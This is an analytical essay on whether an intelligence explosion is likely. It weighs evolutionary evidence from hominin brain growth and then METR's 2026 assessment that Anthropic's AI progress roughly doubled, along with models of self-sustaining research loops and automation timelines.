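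Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could do more and more AI research, or collect its own data and learn from it much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and easier to test as it happens. But he objects to using evolution as evidence that a fast takeoff will occur. He thinks that once we know what caused the human jump, and that AI development lacks this cause, we should stop citing human evolution in AI forecasts altogether.

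*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical examples, since nearly every example has causes that don't apply to the new case. The objection seems right. The rise of culture is still an example of a learning process that became much faster once it could build on its own results, and it can be informative even if AI doesn't repeat the details.

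### Fitness is not intelligence

The fossil record shows which brains survived, and survival is only indirectly related to intelligence. For a larger brain to increase fitness, the extra tissue has to improve thinking, and better thinking has to produce more descendants. Yudkowsky illustrates the weakness of the second step with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his century, who had only one child.

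A small difference in intelligence can produce a large difference in fitness. A tennis player who is 1% better than everyone else may win most of the prize money, so her winnings overstate how much better she is. If hominins preferred the most intelligent available mate, a slight advantage in intelligence could likewise bring many more children. An AI trying to design a better learning method doesn't get this disproportionate benefit from being slightly more intelligent than other AIs.

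A large gain in intelligence can also add little to fitness. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that infectious disease killed a large share of people for most of history, and that the brain competes with the immune system for energy. New mutations damage every part of the body, and selection is fastest at removing those that most reduce survival. If resistance to malaria saved more lives than planning a slightly better hunt, mutations that made people a little less intelligent could remain for a long time.

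Brains may have stopped growing only because larger ones would have needed too much food and caused too many problems with childbirth and disease. The levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that more intelligence would have been useless, or even difficult to produce. It is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, for much the same reason that the earlier growth is weak evidence for one.

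### Observers exist only where intelligence evolved

The record may also make the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was. If intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those planets. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012. Their main conclusion, as Yudkowsky summarises it, depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. Under some of them, no correction for this effect is needed.

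He explains this with an example about picking locks. Suppose one lock takes between zero and 200 hours to open and another takes between zero and 20, with every time in each range equally likely. Each person has two hours to open both. Very few succeed, and those who do spend an average of about 40 minutes on each lock, even though the first is ten times as hard. We can't tell from their times which lock was harder, because anyone who took a typical amount of time on either one failed to finish.

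The same reasoning predicts that any extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spread out across the history of life. If there were five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took three million years or less would be about 0.4%. The chance that it took 50 million years or less, roughly the time between mouse-like ancestors and people, would be about 6%. So Yudkowsky thinks a hidden barrier is much more likely to lie far back, perhaps at the origin of complex cells, than between *Australopithecus* and us.

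This answers one objection to the argument from apes, namely that the last part of our evolution was an extremely lucky accident. It doesn't completely rule out such an accident, because the wait for it could have begun long before *Australopithecus*. But even a step that is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. For example, animals have almost never evolved freely rotating wheels, because half a wheel is useless, but people can plan a whole wheel before they build it.

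### Hominids did not redesign their own brains

No hominin ever used its intelligence to change the brain's learning method. Natural selection made the changes, and it didn't become more effective as brains improved. Yudkowsky uses this difference between hominins and self-rewriting AI to argue for an explosion. If natural selection could steadily improve intelligence without foresight, he expects improvement to accelerate when an intelligent system directs it.

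The growth equation shows how much this depends on the shape of the record. Let X be the total amount of selection so far, and suppose ability is A = X^p. Under constant selection, X grows at a steady rate. If the mind takes over the work and improves X at a rate proportional to its own ability, then

dA/dt = kA^(2 − 1/p).

If p is 1, ability rose linearly under natural selection, and self-improvement produces ordinary exponential growth. If p is 1.25, twice as much selection multiplies ability by about 2.4. The exponent r is then 1.2, and with self-improvement, ability becomes infinite in finite time. If p is 0.83, twice as much selection multiplies ability by about 1.8. In that case r is about 0.8, and the percentage growth rate under self-improvement falls over time.

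No fossil record could distinguish those two numbers. Researchers can measure the volume of a fossil braincase, but not ability or how strongly selection acted on ability. Yudkowsky himself thinks that selection probably acted more strongly on brains as hominins began to compete using their wits. That could explain why brain growth accelerated even if the returns on selection stayed constant or fell slightly.

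The equation also assumes that the mind can improve itself, which is premise 2. Yudkowsky expects most systems either to be too weak to make useful changes and stall, or to be strong enough to improve rapidly, with few in between. But evolution offers no example of either outcome. People have used their intelligence to develop farming, writing, schools and computers, and their progress has accelerated over thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same. This is evidence that knowledge can speed up the search for more knowledge, but not that a learner could speed up its progress by rewriting the way it learns.

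### Predictions about timing

Some of these hypotheses can at least be compared with the dates of brain growth and new technology. The dates fit worst with the simple claim that a slightly better brain quickly led to civilisation, because farming began so long after the first *Homo sapiens*. Culture explains this delay best, but mostly because it allows technology to change without any change in the brain. It explains much less about why brains tripled in size, so rising returns or scaling could still explain that earlier growth.

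| Hypothesis | Expected brain growth | Expected technology | How the record fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change in the brain quickly produced civilisation | A decisive change shortly before civilisation | A burst soon after the change | Badly, because the delay before farming was so long |
| Better algorithms raised the returns on larger brains | Continued growth, perhaps accelerating | No definite timing | Fairly well for brain growth, apart from the pauses, though cheaper food could also explain it |
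| Scale raised intelligence when larger brains became affordable | Growth when food, safety or learning improved | Useful tools before or during growth | Fairly well, since stone tools came before most of the growth, but uncertain dates make it hard to test |
| Selection began to favour technological ability | Changes in size or structure after the shift | Steady improvement from then on | Unevenly, because *Homo heidelbergensis* fits but the long use of similar handaxes does not |
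| Culture began to accumulate | Little or no growth needed during the later takeoff | Slow progress, then acceleration without larger brains | Well for farming and industry, if small groups or poor transmission explain the earlier delay |
| Each gain in intelligence became much harder to evolve | Slower growth over time | Slower progress, unless culture made up for it | Badly for most of the period of growth, but possibly well since brains stopped growing |

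## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The most detailed outside evidence on whether this speeds up their work comes from Anthropic. Its progress on capability tests in the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, and AI probably caused most of the current speed-up.

### What METR measured

The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

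METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its growth since then look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less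 closely to the tests than its competitors do.

Estimates of the acceleration depend partly on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic had previously estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably think that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, without a lasting change of pace.

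Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

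METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. These arrangements are better than a company assessing itself, but the public still has to rely on the judgement of a few people. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that those people disagreed on some points.

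### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as more chips or a few good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown at the old rate, but that wouldn't explain a change of pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.18 times. The AI R&D acceleration, which compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI help, would then be 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The true figure could be slightly higher, because researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period.

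AI probably explains less of the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes an account in which the people involved confirmed that they made the key advances without significant AI help. According to the same account, this is the evidence the company is least able to support in public. If the account is right, human researchers started the acceleration and AI became its main cause later.

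Anthropic's employees give far higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the latest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) raised similar objections in May to an earlier staff survey, including that its sample was too small.

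*My picture of the present in AI* explains why speeding up individuals speeds up overall AI progress much less. It estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress is only about 60% to 80% of all AI progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data. Suppose faster engineering makes algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast. If algorithms are 70% of the total and the rest doesn't change, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3, or about 1.18, times as fast.

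By the same arithmetic, if bigger training runs and extra data kept contributing at the old pace, algorithmic progress must have become 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast to produce the 1.9-fold overall speedup in METR's result.

People still direct most of the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but are much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

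### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures about themselves, but most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster it makes them progress.

Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that this overstates the productivity gain. A model can produce a thousand lines where a careful engineer would have written two hundred, and someone has to maintain the extra code.

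A second measure is the share of the work that AI leads. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. On an internal test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Newer models don't always score higher, so progress on this test is less smooth than the index suggests.

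OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. The figure shows that OpenAI's researchers wanted much more AI help, but it doesn't measure how much they got done with it.

Anthropic's estimates of its own overall acceleration were more cautious than METR's. In August, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of that document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and in its documentation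 for Claude Opus 5.5 it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 fits both "at least 1.5" and "about twice", and METR had data from newer models. The exact number matters mostly for Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

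### One doubling or many?

A single doubling of the pace would not be an intelligence explosion. The table shows progress in years at the old pace. In all three scenarios, the company moves at twice that pace in the first year.

| After | Pace doubles once and stays there | Pace doubles for two years, then falls back | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 4 | 6 |
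| 3 years | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 years | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 years | 10 | 7 | 62 |

METR's result covers roughly the first row, where the three scenarios are identical. A second year of data would distinguish the explosive scenario from the other two, since its pace would be four times the old one. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which is a slight hint of continued acceleration. If the pace had doubled once and stayed there, new models should on average have left the estimate unchanged. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so it could easily be chance.

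The middle scenario is a serious possibility. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In one of the two endings they describe, growth slows because some improvements soon reach a limit. For example, if the code that runs on a chip already achieves half of the chip's possible speed, even a perfect AI programmer can only double that speed.

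The other way is that AI speeds up one part of the work and leaves another unchanged. Suppose a training method has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes the first 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so the method becomes almost twice as efficient. Making the first stage another 100 times cheaper would save less than half a million dollars. Progress would then slow to the rate at which people could improve the second stage, unless AI learned to improve it too.

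METR looked for obstacles of this kind and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments. This finding would be important support for premise 4 if it held up. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Even if the finding is right, progress could continue for a year without continuing to accelerate.

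### When would the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up AI progress without further growth in staff or compute. Anthropic's doubling doesn't show whether its progress meets this test, because the company wasn't holding staff or compute fixed.

The test is whether the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is the return to research, or the returns ratio from the growth equations. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The second is how much better models get when the software improves. Studies of the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest that models gain about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold, so tripling it adds about 7 points. The third is how much each point on the index raises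 research productivity.

With a return of 1, ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves, so progress slows unless each tripling of efficiency also triples the research effort. A 7-point improvement in the models therefore has to make research about three times as productive, a threshold of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. At that rate, 7 points make research only about 1.9 times as productive, so with fixed staff and compute the next tripling would take longer than the last.

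The 9% estimate comes from how much more productive engineers say they have become since coding agents arrived. For example, if engineers became four times as productive while the index rose 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point over the same rise, they would have to become about nine times as productive.

METR considers this kind of evidence very weak. If engineers overestimate their gains, or if the gains don't carry over to research as a whole, the loop is further from the threshold than 9% suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

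The threshold is also very uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been improving. The next table replaces the tripling with other estimates they cite and keeps their other assumptions the same.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (the first stage of training, small models only) | 0.37 | 42% |
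| 3-fold (their central assumption) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to make the loop self-sustaining, but under the lowest, the loop would have to be almost five times as strong. The conclusion that it isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends as much on the history of AI software as on what AI agents can do now.

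The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. On Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9).

METR's report, which appeared after both calculations, is better evidence that AI help affects real progress because it relies on the models' test scores as well as on what employees say. But it measures how fast Anthropic is progressing now, whereas both calculations concern how much each further improvement in AI would speed it up. Suppose two companies have each doubled their research productivity with AI, but the first needed a 16-point improvement on the index to do it and the second needed only 8. The first gained about 4% per point and the second about 9%, so the second has a much stronger feedback loop even though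 they are equally fast today.

If the loop has become twice as strong since September, which is a generous assumption, Cunningham and colleagues' figure would rise from 9% to 18%, above their threshold, but Naam's loop would still have to become 2.5 to five times stronger to reach his. METR's findings give reason to think that the September estimates were too low, but they don't show that the loop has crossed either threshold.

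A loop that would fade with fixed compute could keep going in practice, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund much of the companies' spending. They expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Shortages of electricity or capital may also limit growth in compute.

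### How soon could AI take over the research?

Some forecasters think AI could be doing nearly all AI research within about a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on who leads its research. He expects Claude to lead it by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that, based on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

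Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Anthropic's share of AI-led work rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches half in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. If it follows an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle, it reaches half in October 2026 and 95% by March 2027. Todd's dates are close to the straight-line dates. Both curves would be too fast if the remaining work is the hardest to automate, which seems likely because Anthropic finds its models weakest at choosing goals.

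Forecasters have underestimated the speed-up at least once. METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These misses are a good reason to take the early dates seriously, although the people who were surprised in 2026 could overcorrect.

Even full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas could still get harder to find faster than the AI improved, as Cunningham and colleagues point out in criticising Good's inference. Full automation could also happen later than the technology allows, since companies may keep people in the work for legal or practical reasons.

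### A company is not a self-rewriting program

At Anthropic, people and models build better models together, which supports the weaker form of premise 2. This is almost no evidence for the strong form, because no model there rewrites its own learning method unaided. The successful laboratory experiments in self-modification also mostly changed only a scaffold.

It also isn't clear that the models are getting better at everything. The index consists of well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed for such tasks from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. If only the narrow abilities accelerate, AI software could become much more efficient without leaving human ability behind in general, as the original argument predicts it will.

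The timing of training runs also limits how quickly one model can help build the next. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026, the first in July, the second in August to September, and the third in September to October. If each run took three months or more, as frontier training runs can, the runs must have overlapped. The second model then couldn't have helped plan the third from the start, so a full cycle of one model helping to build the next would take longer than the month or two between finished models.

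Employees have seen a series of steadily more useful systems, which is the gradual pattern Christiano expects. People outside the company see less. By the time METR published, outsiders had learned of three models they couldn't use, and of an acceleration that was hard to detect in the models they could use. If the gap between what insiders and outsiders see widens, a takeoff that looks gradual inside a laboratory could still look sudden to everyone else.
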